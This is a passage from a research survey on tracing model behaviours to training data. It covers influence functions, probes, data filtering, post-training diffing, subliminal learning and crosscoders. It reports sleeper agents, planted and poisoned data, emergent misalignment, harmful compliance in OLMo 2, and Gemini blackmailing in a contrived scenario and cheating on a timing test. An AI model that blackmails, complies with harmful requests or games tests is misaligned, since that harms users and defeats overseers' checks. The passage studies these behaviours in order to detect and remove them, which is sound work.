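This takes as long as an ordinary influence function, about 20 minutes per 1,000 training examples in the researchers' timing, plus the time to estimate the inverse Hessian. They also derive two shortcuts that need no gradients. The derivation replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, and does the same with a second matrix that links the test answer to the training example. It then approximates what remains by a difference in activations. The result is called *Projection Difference*:

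$$v^\top\left[a(x, y) - a(x, y')\right],$$

where $x$ is now a training prompt, $y$ is the training answer and $y'$ is the answer the model would have given anyway. Leaving out the second term gives the *Vector Filter*, $v^\top a(x, y)$. Projection Difference took 142 seconds for the same 1,000 examples, mostly to generate the answers $y'$, and the Vector Filter took 57.

The second term matters when the model already has some of the trait. If a model already flatters its users, a flattering training answer points strongly along the direction but teaches the model little. The Vector Filter still scores that answer highly, but Projection Difference does not. The derivation shows how the methods are related, but it does not guarantee that the shortcuts are accurate, because neither matrix is close to the identity in a real network.

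### Emergent misalignment as a test case

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour after training on narrow bad data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code also gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The effect is a convenient test for attribution because the datasets are small enough to retrain on repeatedly and insecure code shares few words with harmful advice.

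Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to school maths problems. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the examples with each method, removed the highest- or lowest-ranked ones, retrained, and had a language model score the results for "evil" or sycophancy from 0 to 100. Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on every dataset and for both traits. The scores these two methods gave the examples were only moderately correlated (0.37 to 0.45 on three of the four datasets), so the methods select different examples.

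Training on all the insecure code gave an evil score of about 1, while training on only the most influential 10 to 20% of it gave about 10. The shortcuts worked well when the bad data resembled the misbehaviour, as with medical advice and opinions. The Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on wrong maths solutions, perhaps because they don't resemble evil behaviour.

Since half the data was harmless, a method could do well in these tests just by telling bad answers from good ones. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) made the task harder by fine-tuning OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of career advice that were all wrong or unsafe. Its method used scored answers rather than an internal direction. The researchers sampled ten answers to each of 44 questions, had a judge score them, and subtracted each question's average from its scores. Weighting each answer's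 gradient by the result cancels much of what good and bad answers share, such as being in English.

The model trained on all the bad advice gave misaligned answers 45% of the time. Removing a random fifth of the data barely changed that rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. These figures come from 12 training runs per condition. The ranking was also predictive between these extremes. When the researchers sorted the data by influence into ten equal groups and trained on one group at a time, the more influential groups generally produced more misalignment.

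The drop from 45% to 40% is small because the examples are largely redundant. A random 5% of the data produced about as much misalignment as the whole set. The least influential 5% still produced a misalignment rate of about 20%, so a low score does not mean an example is harmless.

How well a method recognises bad examples is a poor guide to how well it finds influential ones. Paulo and colleagues compared their influence-function ranking with that of WildGuard, a classifier trained to recognise harmful text. On a half-good, half-bad dataset, WildGuard separated good advice from bad almost perfectly (AUROC 0.9998, against 0.917 for the influence function), but filtering with either changed the misalignment rate by about the same amount. On the all-bad data, removing the examples that WildGuard rated least harmful raised the rate only to about 47%.

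It is unclear why some examples are more influential than others. Overconfident and plainly wrong advice tended to score higher, but selecting data by those qualities had a weaker effect than selecting it by influence. Which examples are influential also depends on the model. Scores computed on Qwen or Llama models were generally less useful for filtering OLMo's data than OLMo's own scores, and on career and educational advice, some pairs of models had negatively correlated rankings. An audit of one model's data may therefore not apply to another model trained on the same data.

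Kowal and colleagues also tried their methods on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2 to 3% are toxic. Fine-tuning a base model on all of the English data raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training only on the 5% that the Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score but an evil score of 0.8. The Vector Filter, the simplest method, did best on this real dataset. Concept Influence did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions when the selection was very small, and better when it was above 10%.

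### Harmful compliance in OLMo 2

In these misalignment experiments, the researchers chose the bad data themselves. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) studies a fault that nobody introduced deliberately. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri compared two published versions of OLMo 2 7B, from just before and just after preference training. The earlier version refused certain harmful requests, but the later one often complied if the prompt also included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. For one request, the later version complied in 95% of attempts when the prompt set a word limit and in none when it didn't.

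To find the source, they represented the change in behaviour and each training example as the same kind of vector. Let $\bar a(x, y)$ be the earlier model's average activations for prompt $x$ and answer $y$. The behaviour vector $b$ compares what the two versions answered, averaged over $m = 150$ prompts that trigger the fault. The datapoint vector $d_j$ compares the accepted answer $y_j^+$ in a preference pair with the rejected answer $y_j^-$:

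$$b = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[\bar a(x_i, y_i^{\text{after}}) - \bar a(x_i, y_i^{\text{before}})\right], \qquad d_j = \bar a(x_j, y_j^{+}) - \bar a(x_j, y_j^{-}).$$

They then ranked all 378,000 preference pairs by the cosine similarity between $d_j$ and $b$, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Since $b$ points from refusing to complying, a pair scores highly if its accepted answer complies and its rejected answer refuses.

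The top-ranked pairs fit that description, and many had detailed instructions about tone and format. The lowest-ranked pairs had the opposite labels, so the dataset trained the model both to refuse and to comply. To check the vector, the researchers added it to the earlier model's activations. The model began to comply with harmful requests, but again only when the prompt included a formatting instruction.

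To test whether the pairs caused the behaviour, the researchers edited the data, repeated the preference training, and measured harmful answers to 120 real user prompts that they had not used to build the vector.

| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful answers | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 top-ranked pairs | 63% | Slightly more refusals of harmless requests |
| Swap the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs | 78% | The same, and slightly worse maths |
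| Remove all pairs with an answer from any of four source models | 84% | No significant change in maths |

The first row is the best evidence about origin because it uses counterfactual retraining. But swapping the labels also adds thousands of new examples of refusing, so part of the 78% comes from what the model learned from them. The third row drops source models, which is possible because 20 language models wrote the answers in the dataset. This is less specific because dropping a source model also removes all its harmless pairs. Different ranking methods picked different sets of four models, and the most effective set came from a variant of the probe.

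The researchers compared the probe with LESS, a gradient-based method, and with a language model that rated how much more toxic the accepted answer was than the rejected one. Both alternatives did better than the probe at the smallest filter size, but the probe did best when the researchers removed 30,000 pairs. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with LESS and $500 with the language model.

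The $30 does not include building the probe. To find the 150 prompts, Xiao and Aranguri used a language model to write 8,000 candidates, then sampled 100 answers to each one from each version of OLMo, both with and without the formatting instruction. They scored all of these answers, about 3.2 million in total. LESS used the same 150 prompts, but the toxicity rating did not need them. The probe's price advantage therefore depends on already having good examples of the fault.

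### The origin of an attention head

Researchers can also trace what a single part of the network does to training data. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) apply influence functions to attention heads, the units that make up an attention module. They mainly study induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. If a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, an induction head makes "B" more probable.

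Their formula has two changes. A measure of how well the head does its job, $f_{\text{probe}}$, replaces the test loss, and the gradients and the Hessian cover only the head's own weights, $\theta_{\text{sub}}$:

$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\nabla_{\theta_{\text{sub}}} L(z)^\top\, \hat H_{\theta_{\text{sub}}}^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta_{\text{sub}}} f_{\text{probe}}.$$

The restriction saves compute but misses indirect effects. An induction head relies on earlier heads that record which token came before, so a text that trains those heads can help the induction head without changing its own weights.

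Chen and colleagues tested the scores on four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, whose developers published the training data and its exact order. They scored all the text from the period of training in which the heads appear, then repeated that period with changes. In one version they blocked learning from the most influential samples, at most 10% of the total, and in another they inserted extra copies of those samples. Blocking the samples delayed or weakened the heads, and adding copies made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with random samples had little effect.

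Many of the top samples were highly repetitive, including XML files, LaTeX source, database records, and a meaningless string that repeats "Aczg". That makes sense for a head that copies repeated patterns, but a developer cleaning a training corpus might well delete such text as junk. The researchers also had a language model describe the patterns and write programs to generate more text like them. Adding the generated text raised the induction score by 10 to 16% in all four models. Patterns found with the 14-million-parameter model helped the largest model more than patterns found with the largest model itself.

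However, these texts affect when the heads form more than whether they form. The heads eventually reached similar strength with or without the changes. Even when the researchers blocked learning from 95% of the samples in the period, the induction score still rose. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) had similarly reported that no small set of examples was critical to learning concepts in hidden layers. Nearly any large sample of text seems to produce induction heads, so it would be wrong to attribute them to XML.

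The same experiments also provide evidence about in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text in the prompt to predict later text. Researchers had long suspected that this ability depends on induction heads. When Chen and colleagues slowed the formation of these heads, in-context learning got worse, and when they sped it up, in-context learning improved. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but repetitive text might also improve in-context learning in some other way, and Chen and colleagues accept that such confounders are possible. They also applied the scores to OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, but only read the top-scoring samples and did not retrain the models.

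### Inspecting preference data before training

All of these methods require someone to know what to look for. Xiao and Aranguri tried to avoid this requirement by comparing random user prompts with random preference pairs and grouping those with similar vectors. One group contained harmful requests that OLMo 2 had begun to comply with. This result is based only on similarity, and they do not claim that the grouping would have helped them discover the role of formatting instructions.

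In June 2026, Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* announced a way to forecast what preference training will do before running it. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Anatomy of Post-Training*. They run the preference data through a model that has not yet had preference training and record which sparse autoencoder latents are active in each answer. Single latents are often too narrow to describe a behaviour, so the researchers group latents that tend to be active together and treat each group as a concept.

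For preference pair $i$ and concept $m$, let $u_{i,m}$ be positive if the concept is more active in the accepted answer and negative if it is more active in the rejected one. For a set $B_k$ of similar pairs, the forecast depends on

$$\Delta_{k,m} = \operatorname{mean}_{i \in B_k} u_{i,m} - \operatorname{mean}_{i \notin B_k} u_{i,m}.$$

A large positive value suggests that training on these pairs will make the model express the concept more often. The second term is there because accepted answers may be longer than rejected ones, which makes many latents more active across the whole dataset.

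The researchers analysed Dolci, a public set of about 260,000 preference pairs for the OLMo 3 models, and then trained Llama-3.1-8B on it to check their forecasts of how much each concept would change. Across the whole dataset, the forecasts explained 90% of the variation in these changes ($R^2 = 0.9$). They explained 58% for concepts tied to a particular kind of prompt, which often makes up only about 0.1% of the data. Both figures measure changes in latents on Dolci's own prompts, so they don't directly show how well the method forecasts what users would see.

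Separate tests did find that, after preference training, the model complied with more harmful requests, invented more web links on sensitive topics, and praised users for nonsensical ideas about physics. It also became more likely to write fan fiction in which characters kill the fish in a pond by passing gas, a change few people would think to test for. Ai2 (2026), the institute that develops OLMo, notes that the work depended on access to the individual preference pairs, the intermediate versions of the model and the training recipes, all of which it publishes.

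A correct forecast shows that the data as a whole had the expected effect, but not that the highlighted pairs caused it. For the fan fiction, Bhalla and colleagues removed the matching examples and trained again, and the tendency still grew somewhat. They then found a much larger group of similar stories in the SFT data from the previous training stage. They also compared several ways of changing the data or the training for four behaviours tied to particular prompts. Even the best one gave a statistically reliable reduction only for the invented links. Goodfire promises in its announcement to trace behaviours to "the responsible data", which is more than these results support.

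Harmful compliance was easier to reduce. The most consistent method, across models from 7 to 70 billion parameters, was reward shaping, which trains the model on $r' = r - \lambda s$, where $r$ is the original reward and $s$ is the concept's score. Raising $\lambda$ can push a behaviour well past the level it had before preference training. Success with this method therefore shows that researchers can control the behaviour, but gives little evidence about which examples taught it.

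### Rankings checked only against labels

Some promising results in this area come without retraining. Kowal and colleagues trained a 33-million-parameter sleeper agent and looked for latents that appeared only after the harmful training. They used crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained so that latents from different models can be compared, and gave the search no information about the trigger. Influence scores for those latents still identified the harmful training examples with an average precision of about 0.95, where 1 is perfect. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) also scores its activation-based method by how highly it ranks examples that researchers had planted.

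These tests measure whether a method recognises the planted examples, which can differ from finding the examples that matter most, as the comparison with WildGuard showed. Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find. *The Model Organism Lottery* reports that test models are often easier to interpret when they acquire a behaviour in a separate round of fine-tuning than when they acquire it during their normal training. Retraining on less artificial data has given worse results. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, neither probes nor gradient-based methods did better than random filtering on most of the broad behaviours.

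## Why does removing the suspected training data often leave the behaviour in place?

The simplest reason is redundancy. Suppose documents A and B are each enough to teach a model some trait, and nothing else in the training data teaches it. Let $f(S)$ be 1 if a model trained on the set $S$ has the trait and 0 if it does not. Then

$$f(\{A,B\}) = f(\{A\}) = f(\{B\}) = 1, \qquad f(\varnothing) = 0.$$

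Leave-one-out retraining therefore gives both documents a score of zero, although together they are the whole cause.

The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the credit differently. It averages the change each document makes when it is added, over every possible order of adding the documents. Whichever of A and B is added first produces the trait, so each scores ½. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance* (2026) proves that, in general, $m$ interchangeable documents each get $1/m$ of their joint value, while their leave-one-out scores are all zero. But a fair division of credit does not predict the effect of a deletion. With ten such documents, each scores 0.1, and deleting nine of them still changes nothing.

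This makes data filtering difficult. If a filter has a 90% chance of catching each of the ten documents, independently of the others, it has only a 35% chance of catching all ten. With a hundred documents, the chance of catching them all falls to about 1 in 38,000.

Adding up individual scores can also overestimate a group's effect. According to *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026), this can happen with two near-duplicates, because each may look highly influential on its own. The paper adds a correction for every pair of examples in a group, and its estimates tracked the results of retraining much better than earlier methods did across six combinations of dataset and model. Correcting for pairs is not always enough, however, because if three documents each suffice to teach a trait, removing any two of them has no effect.

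Near-copies are the easy case because a developer can recognise them. Recent experiments suggest that data that does not visibly show a trait can also produce it.

### Swapping answers instead of deleting them

Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that filtering bad answers out of the SFT data often works surprisingly poorly. The team had good reason to look for the origin of Gemini's traits in SFT. Its SFT-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had behaved much like the production models, which suggests that SFT and pretraining may account for most of these traits. One test in that comparison counted how often the model cheated when asked to speed up a program timed by a script it could not edit. Another used 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users, although Google DeepMind warns that many of the problems its automated graders flagged there are probably false alarms.

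To find out why, it studied three "hereditary traits", which the SFT-only Gemini has and other models lack:

- **Date confusion.** The model summarises documents dated 2026, and a grader counts how often it doubts the date. There are 800 such prompts.
- **Blackmail.** The score is how often the model resorts to blackmail in a highly contrived scenario that gives it the opportunity.
- **Negative emotion.** The user repeatedly tells the model that it is wrong, and a grader rates the emotion in its replies from 0 to 10.

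The team's method, *post-training diffing*, compares two training pipelines, one whose final model has the trait and one whose final model does not. Here they were the pipelines of Gemini 3 Flash and Olmo 3. The pipelines differ in the pretrained model, the SFT prompts and the SFT answers, so the experiments exchange these parts separately:

1. Fine-tune the pretrained Gemini model on Olmo's prompts with Olmo's answers. If the trait remains, it probably comes from pretraining, or from situations that neither set of prompts covers.
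2. Keep Olmo's prompts but have another Gemini model write the answers. If the trait is absent in the first experiment and present in this one, the answers make the difference.
3. Use Gemini answers for some prompts and Olmo answers for the rest, retrain, and see which answers matter.

Researchers can swap the answers in the suspected training data instead of deleting the examples. This keeps the prompts and the amount of data the same, and it changes the model more than deletion does, so the effect is easier to measure. Google DeepMind compares this to activation patching, where researchers usually learn more by inserting an activation from another run than by setting it to zero.

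The experiments used 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's SFT data. Gemini 3 Flash showed little of the date confusion or blackmail after training on the original Olmo answers, which came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Both traits persisted after training on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to the same prompts. Training on answers from Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1 also left little of either trait, so the result is not specific to Olmo's data.

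Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team replaced Gemini's prompts with Olmo's, but hardly depended on who wrote the answers. Perhaps Olmo's prompts contain too few frustrating situations to teach the model how to react to them, or perhaps Gemini's SFT data has frustrated answers to prompts that Olmo's data lacks. Pretraining also seems to matter, since the Gemini model scored higher on negative emotion than the Olmo model after training on the same Olmo data.

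The team then looked for which answers passed on date confusion and blackmail. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, either the Gemini or the Olmo answer mentioned a date. A model trained on Gemini answers to those prompts and Olmo answers to the rest showed date confusion, but a model trained on the reverse did not. The same test on the 540 prompts where either answer contained role-play gave the same result for blackmail.

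Simply dropping these prompts, however, had almost no effect on either trait. The remaining Gemini answers were enough to produce the behaviour, just as document B is enough without document A. Google DeepMind calls the two subsets both sufficient and necessary, but the claim of necessity holds only if other answers replace Gemini's. Using Olmo's answers to the date prompts removes Gemini's expressions of doubt about the date and also trains the model to handle dated material without them. That training apparently outweighs whatever the other 9,266 answers contribute. A successful swap therefore shows that a developer can control the trait through these prompts, and the test with Gemini answers on those prompts alone shows that they can cause it, but neither result shows that they were its only source.

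The two traits also differ in how concentrated their causes are. As the team raised the share of randomly chosen Gemini answers, date confusion increased smoothly, while blackmail was noisier and seemed to need fewer of them. None of the other subsets affected date confusion more than their size would predict, but almost all affected blackmail. In one case, the team used Gemini answers only for 89 prompts from a safety dataset that one of the models had refused. These made up less than 1% of the data, but blackmail still increased.

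Blackmail results are harder to interpret than date confusion results because a model must first notice the opportunity. The fine-tuned Olmo model almost never did, so limited ability probably explains why it didn't blackmail. The version of Gemini 3 Flash trained on Olmo's answers noticed the opportunity only slightly less often than the other versions, but was the least likely to use it once noticed. This supports the claim that training on the answers made Gemini less inclined to blackmail.

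### Which explanations survive?

Google DeepMind began with seven explanations for why filtering fails. The experiments weaken several of them for date confusion and blackmail:

| Explanation | Evidence from the experiments |
|---|---|
| Mild examples of the trait get past the filter and generalise to stronger forms | Still possible |
| Subliminal learning: unrelated data carries the trait between models with the same starting weights | Weakened, since teacher and student had different starting weights |
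| The model learns from SFT that it is Gemini, and draws on what pretraining taught it about Gemini | Simple versions weakened, since one "Gemini-ness" signal should move all three traits together |
| The model infers a character from the SFT answers, and that character also has the trait | Still possible, with mild support from the gradual effect of mixing answers |
| The prompts leave the relevant situation open, so the model reverts to habits from pretraining | Weakened, since the same prompts gave different results with different answers |
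| Certain prompts cause the trait whatever the answers are | Weakened for the same reason |
| Pretraining fixed the trait, and no SFT data could remove it | Weakened, since Olmo's answers largely removed it |

The two best explanations are hard to tell apart. A Gemini answer about cooking might contain a trace of doubt too faint for a grader to flag, or it might contain no doubt but still suggest the kind of assistant that would doubt the date. Under either explanation, removing the obvious examples would not remove the trait. The team does not know which data points, or which of their properties, let the trait return after filtering.

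Teachers with higher scores tended to have students with higher scores. But compared with their students, teachers were more confused about the date and less inclined to blackmail. The team interprets this mismatch as evidence that students don't simply absorb every trait of their teacher.

A practical weakness of the method is that someone has to guess the right subset, as the team did. The link between role-play and blackmail is plausible in hindsight, because a model that readily plays characters may treat the blackmail scenario as a story. When a trait's link to other behaviour is less obvious, the swaps might never reveal the relevant prompts.

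### Filtering OLMo 3

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tested filtering on a model with public training data. They started from OLMo 3 7B after mid-training, a stage between pretraining and SFT that concentrates on maths, code, instructions and reasoning. To save compute, they used LoRA to fine-tune it on a 1% sample of the public SFT data, about 25,000 examples. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices.

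They chose seven behaviours that were stronger after SFT: bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, giving answers favourable to the Chinese government, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. For each, they ranked the training examples with a probe, a language-model judge, activation-based methods and EK-FAC. They removed the top 10% or 25%, retrained, and compared the result with that of removing the same number of examples at random.

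Refusal was the only behaviour for which targeted removal clearly beat random removal. Removing the 2,500 highest-ranked documents did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" any less often, which is especially striking because so few documents validate feelings openly. Only about 0.2% of them, or 50 in the sample, contain "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". For bold text, Rosser and Lee deleted every bold marker from the training data, so they did not have to find the right documents, but the share of answers with bold text still did not fall.

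The ranking methods themselves were not useless. Rosser and Lee checked them on a mixture of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, and 6,000 ordinary conversations. Each method removed 6,000 examples:

| Method | Risky examples among those removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.2% |
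| Activations | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0% |

The judge left 163 risky examples in the data, which were too few to cause any measured misalignment. So misalignment requires a fair number of risky examples, and ordinary conversations do not supply them. The activation-based method removed fewer risky examples than EK-FAC but reduced misalignment more, perhaps because the ones it removed were more influential.

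Training on unrelated data gives the best clue to why filtering worked here and on OLMo 2's preference data, but not on most of OLMo 3's broad behaviours. When Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the model only on coding problems, or only on reasoning and science problems, all the broad behaviours appeared to some extent, though bold text and validation of feelings were weaker. Refusal did not increase, but it returned when the coding data also included the documents that the judge or the probe had ranked highest for refusal. Refusal therefore depends on particular examples, while almost any fine-tuning data seems to bring out the other behaviours.

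Rosser and Lee suspect that the other habits existed before SFT, as parts of an assistant character the model learned in mid-training. The mid-training data includes an earlier instruction dataset that Ai2 partly reused for SFT. SFT may only make the model adopt that character more consistently. Their measurements support this. On the behaviour questions, the mid-trained model gave a usable assistant answer 14.5% of the time, against 49% for their fine-tuned version. When they began the mid-trained model's reasoning with the word "Okay", or counted only usable answers, its behaviour moved closer to the fine-tuned model's, and for some behaviours the difference disappeared. So part of what they had tried to filter out was just the ability to act as a chatbot.

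They also repeated part of the experiment on the model from before mid-training. Filtering worked somewhat better on that model, especially for validating feelings at the 10% level, as one would expect if mid-training was an extra source of the behaviour.

This explanation is incomplete. In another test, Rosser and Lee cut off answers just before a behaviour appeared and let both models continue. By that measure, SFT did teach the model to validate feelings, yet filtering had still failed on the mid-trained model. The published OLMo 3 also gives usable answers 98% of the time, twice as often as their inexpensive version, so full SFT may respond to filtering differently. The successful OLMo 2 case differs from the failures in several ways, including the training stage, the type of data and the choice of a fault that appeared during that same stage. No experiment has varied these factors one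 at a time. The results fit the idea that filtering works when the rest of the data does not produce the trait, but they don't establish it as a general rule.

### How can unrelated data carry a trait?

In the most extreme case, called *subliminal learning*, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model through data unrelated to that trait, so a filter has nothing to find. In the best-known experiment, Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model to love owls and had it write number sequences. They deleted anything that referred to owls and fine-tuned a student on the numbers. The student then named owls more often when asked for its favourite animal.

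Teacher and student usually have to start from the same weights. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites a mathematical proof that helps to explain this. Suppose both models start at weights $\theta_0$, and training moves the teacher by a small amount $\Delta_T$. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

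$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^\top J\,\Delta_T, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_T^\top \Delta_S = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student's step can be tiny, but it never points away from the teacher's, whatever the input is about. If the teacher took a small step that reduced some loss, imitating the teacher cannot raise that loss. This guarantee doesn't hold when the two models start from different weights, because the student's $J$ then no longer matches the teacher's.

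The proof applies to small steps and does not predict how strong the effect will be. It also does not cover a teacher that only has an instruction in its prompt. For such cases, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) claim in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the instruction to love an animal acts much like a steering vector, which is a direction that a researcher adds to a model's activations to shift its behaviour. They also claim that fine-tuning on the numbers the teacher produces installs a similar vector in the student.

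To measure both vectors, they compared average activations in the residual stream on the same number prompts $x$:

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[h_{\text{ref}}(s_{\text{trait}}, x) - h_{\text{ref}}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\right],$$

$$v_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[h_{\text{student}}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x) - h_{\text{ref}}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\right].$$

Here $h_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's activation, $s_{\text{trait}}$ is an instruction such as "You love cats", and $s_{\text{neutral}}$ is a neutral instruction. The cosine similarity between the two vectors rose steadily during training on 10,000 examples, but stayed near 0.1 for students trained on numbers from a teacher without the trait.

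Similarity alone would not show that the vectors cause anything, so Blank and colleagues intervened on both the teacher and the student. When they removed the teacher's vector while the teacher was writing the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the trait. When they replaced the instruction with the vector, the student did acquire it. In the trained student, they reset only the component along its learned vector to the original model's value, which removed more than half of the trait-related behaviour. Adding the student's vector to the original model produced the trait without fine-tuning, though it did not reproduce the full effect in Qwen, one of their two main models.

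This account explains why some traits fail to transfer. For 16 animals, the researchers measured how well the teacher's vector could steer the original Qwen model and how strongly the trait appeared in a student. The two measures had a correlation of 0.75. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs could not steer the model at all, and students did not learn to prefer those animals. The preference for peacocks looked like an exception after two passes through the data, but students learned it after ten.

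It also suggests why the effect rarely crosses between models. A steering vector that changes what a model says about cats also has side effects on unrelated output, such as slightly different numbers. Filtering removes the statements about cats but leaves these side effects. A copy of the same model can reduce its loss on those numbers by learning the vector, whereas a different model represents concepts in different directions and gains little from doing so. When Blank and colleagues steered OLMo 3 with its own vector for a trait, its loss on Qwen's number sequences went up. Students even learned random vectors, which had no recognisable effect on their opinions.

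*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* traces the signal to a few "divergence tokens", where teachers with different preferences would have chosen differently. Leaving those tokens out of training removed most of the transfer, and paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) examines why experiments tend to need tens of thousands of examples. It treats the student's task as recovering a hidden vector from weak, noisy evidence. Rescaling the training signal with the Fisher matrix, which measures how sensitive the model's outputs are to each direction, makes the recovered vector much more accurate.

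It is unclear how often subliminal learning happens in ordinary training. In Blank and colleagues' experiments, it appeared only with LoRA and with optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step size separately for each weight. Training all the weights did not transfer the preference in any of the three models they tried. Plain gradient descent also failed because a few weights with very large gradients drowned out the signal, although they mention concurrent work in which it succeeded with careful tuning. These results, along with the different starting weights in the Gemini experiments, make subliminal learning an unlikely explanation for date confusion.

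A trait can also remain inside a student after it has stopped showing. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* followed one harmless preference through ten generations of students, each a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained on the previous student's output. By the tenth generation, the students never expressed the preference when given no special context. However, a probe for it still read 0.575 of the teacher's value, and adding the tenth student's change in activations to the original model made that model express the preference. Checking only a model's answers after a round of filtering could therefore miss a trait that partly remains.

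### Finding the documents in a planted case

Traits can also pass between models that do not share starting weights. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, in *GhostBusters* (November 2026), cite experiments in which negative emotion, blackmail and political censorship passed through ordinary training answers, even after filtering had removed the documents that openly showed them. But Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026), in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, found that censorship did not transfer when they trained students on financial answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model that is heavily censored on China-sensitive questions. The students remained as uncensored as the American model they started from. The study comes from a company that sells AI for finance. It covers one narrow subject, so broader training data might have given a different result.

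*GhostBusters* looks for the source of such a trait in a dataset where the researchers already know the answer. A teacher model that strongly prefers a particular subject writes replies to ordinary instructions, and a filter deletes open references to the subject. A student model trained on the filtered replies still picks up the preference. Each reply also has a clean version, written by a teacher without the preference.

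The detailed results come from Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), a satirical summary by a language model, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Each planted dataset contained 4,000 replies, and Gemma 3 12B was both teacher and student. The first task was to identify the hidden preference. The researchers' method, GradDiff, gets no hint about the subject and returns a set of labelled latents. For the four planted preferences, the labels were British spelling, devotional language, US politics and Soviet history, each of which fits its subject. Labels from a rival method, ActDiff, were less obviously related to the subjects.

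GradDiff identifies a theme but not the documents responsible. To find those, the researchers ranked individual replies and replaced the top 1% with their clean versions. Before the replacement, the student mentioned the favoured subject 63% of the time. Replacing a random 1% lowered this to 61%, and replacing replies chosen by a language-model judge lowered it to 54%. Choosing them with MAGIC, which differentiates through the training run, lowered it to 37%, and a new variant, SwapMagic, lowered it to 31%.

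Forty replies out of 4,000 thus accounted for about half of the behaviour, and a judge that read the text mostly failed to identify them. In the risky-finance test, by contrast, the judge was the best method. A judge can recognise risky advice by reading it, but a filtered reply from a biased teacher may look like any other reply.

The researchers also started from the clean dataset and put planted replies into half of it. The student mentioned the subject 66% of the time when SwapMagic chose the replies, and never when they were chosen at random. Some of these documents therefore have much more influence than others, unlike in the example of A and B, where either was enough. A document's influence may also depend on the documents around it. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* that the same examples can have little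 effect in one training set and a large effect in another.

Replacing documents generally worked better than dropping them, as in the Gemini experiments. Replacing randomly chosen documents also helped, so some of the benefit comes from the added clean data. Real training data doesn't come with a clean version of each document, though a developer could have another model answer the same prompts. The ranking methods were also slow and expensive, even on this small dataset. According to Barlark, the researchers call their test unrealistically favourable because the effect of a small data change is unusually easy to estimate there, and their first attempts on more realistic traits failed.

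## What did further training change inside a model?

Ranking training examples requires access to them, and most developers do not publish their data. Anyone with a model's weights from before and after further training can instead compare the internals of the two versions. Researchers call this model diffing, after the diff programs that show software engineers which lines of a file have changed. Fine-tuning takes far less compute than pretraining, so the change is probably smaller than the model as a whole and may be easier to understand. But a difference inside the network may be unrelated to the behaviour in question, and even finding one that causes the behaviour does not reveal which training data produced it.

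The apparent size of the change depends on the measure. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and found that the cosine similarity between its activations before and after never fell below 0.96. Chopra then passed the same activations through a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model. For the version trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, the latents in a late layer had a similarity of only 0.557. Some of that drop may come from the autoencoder itself, because it sets latents below a threshold to zero, so a slight change in the activations can switch a latent off.

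### How a crosscoder compares two models

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder for two models at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), who work at the AI company Anthropic, introduced it in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* as preliminary work. Suppose the two models are a base model and the chat model that developers made from it. Both read the same text $x$, and the crosscoder receives their activations at one layer, $h^{\text{base}}$ and $h^{\text{chat}}$. It computes a single activation $f_j(x) \ge 0$ for each latent $j$, then reconstructs each model's activations with a separate set of directions:

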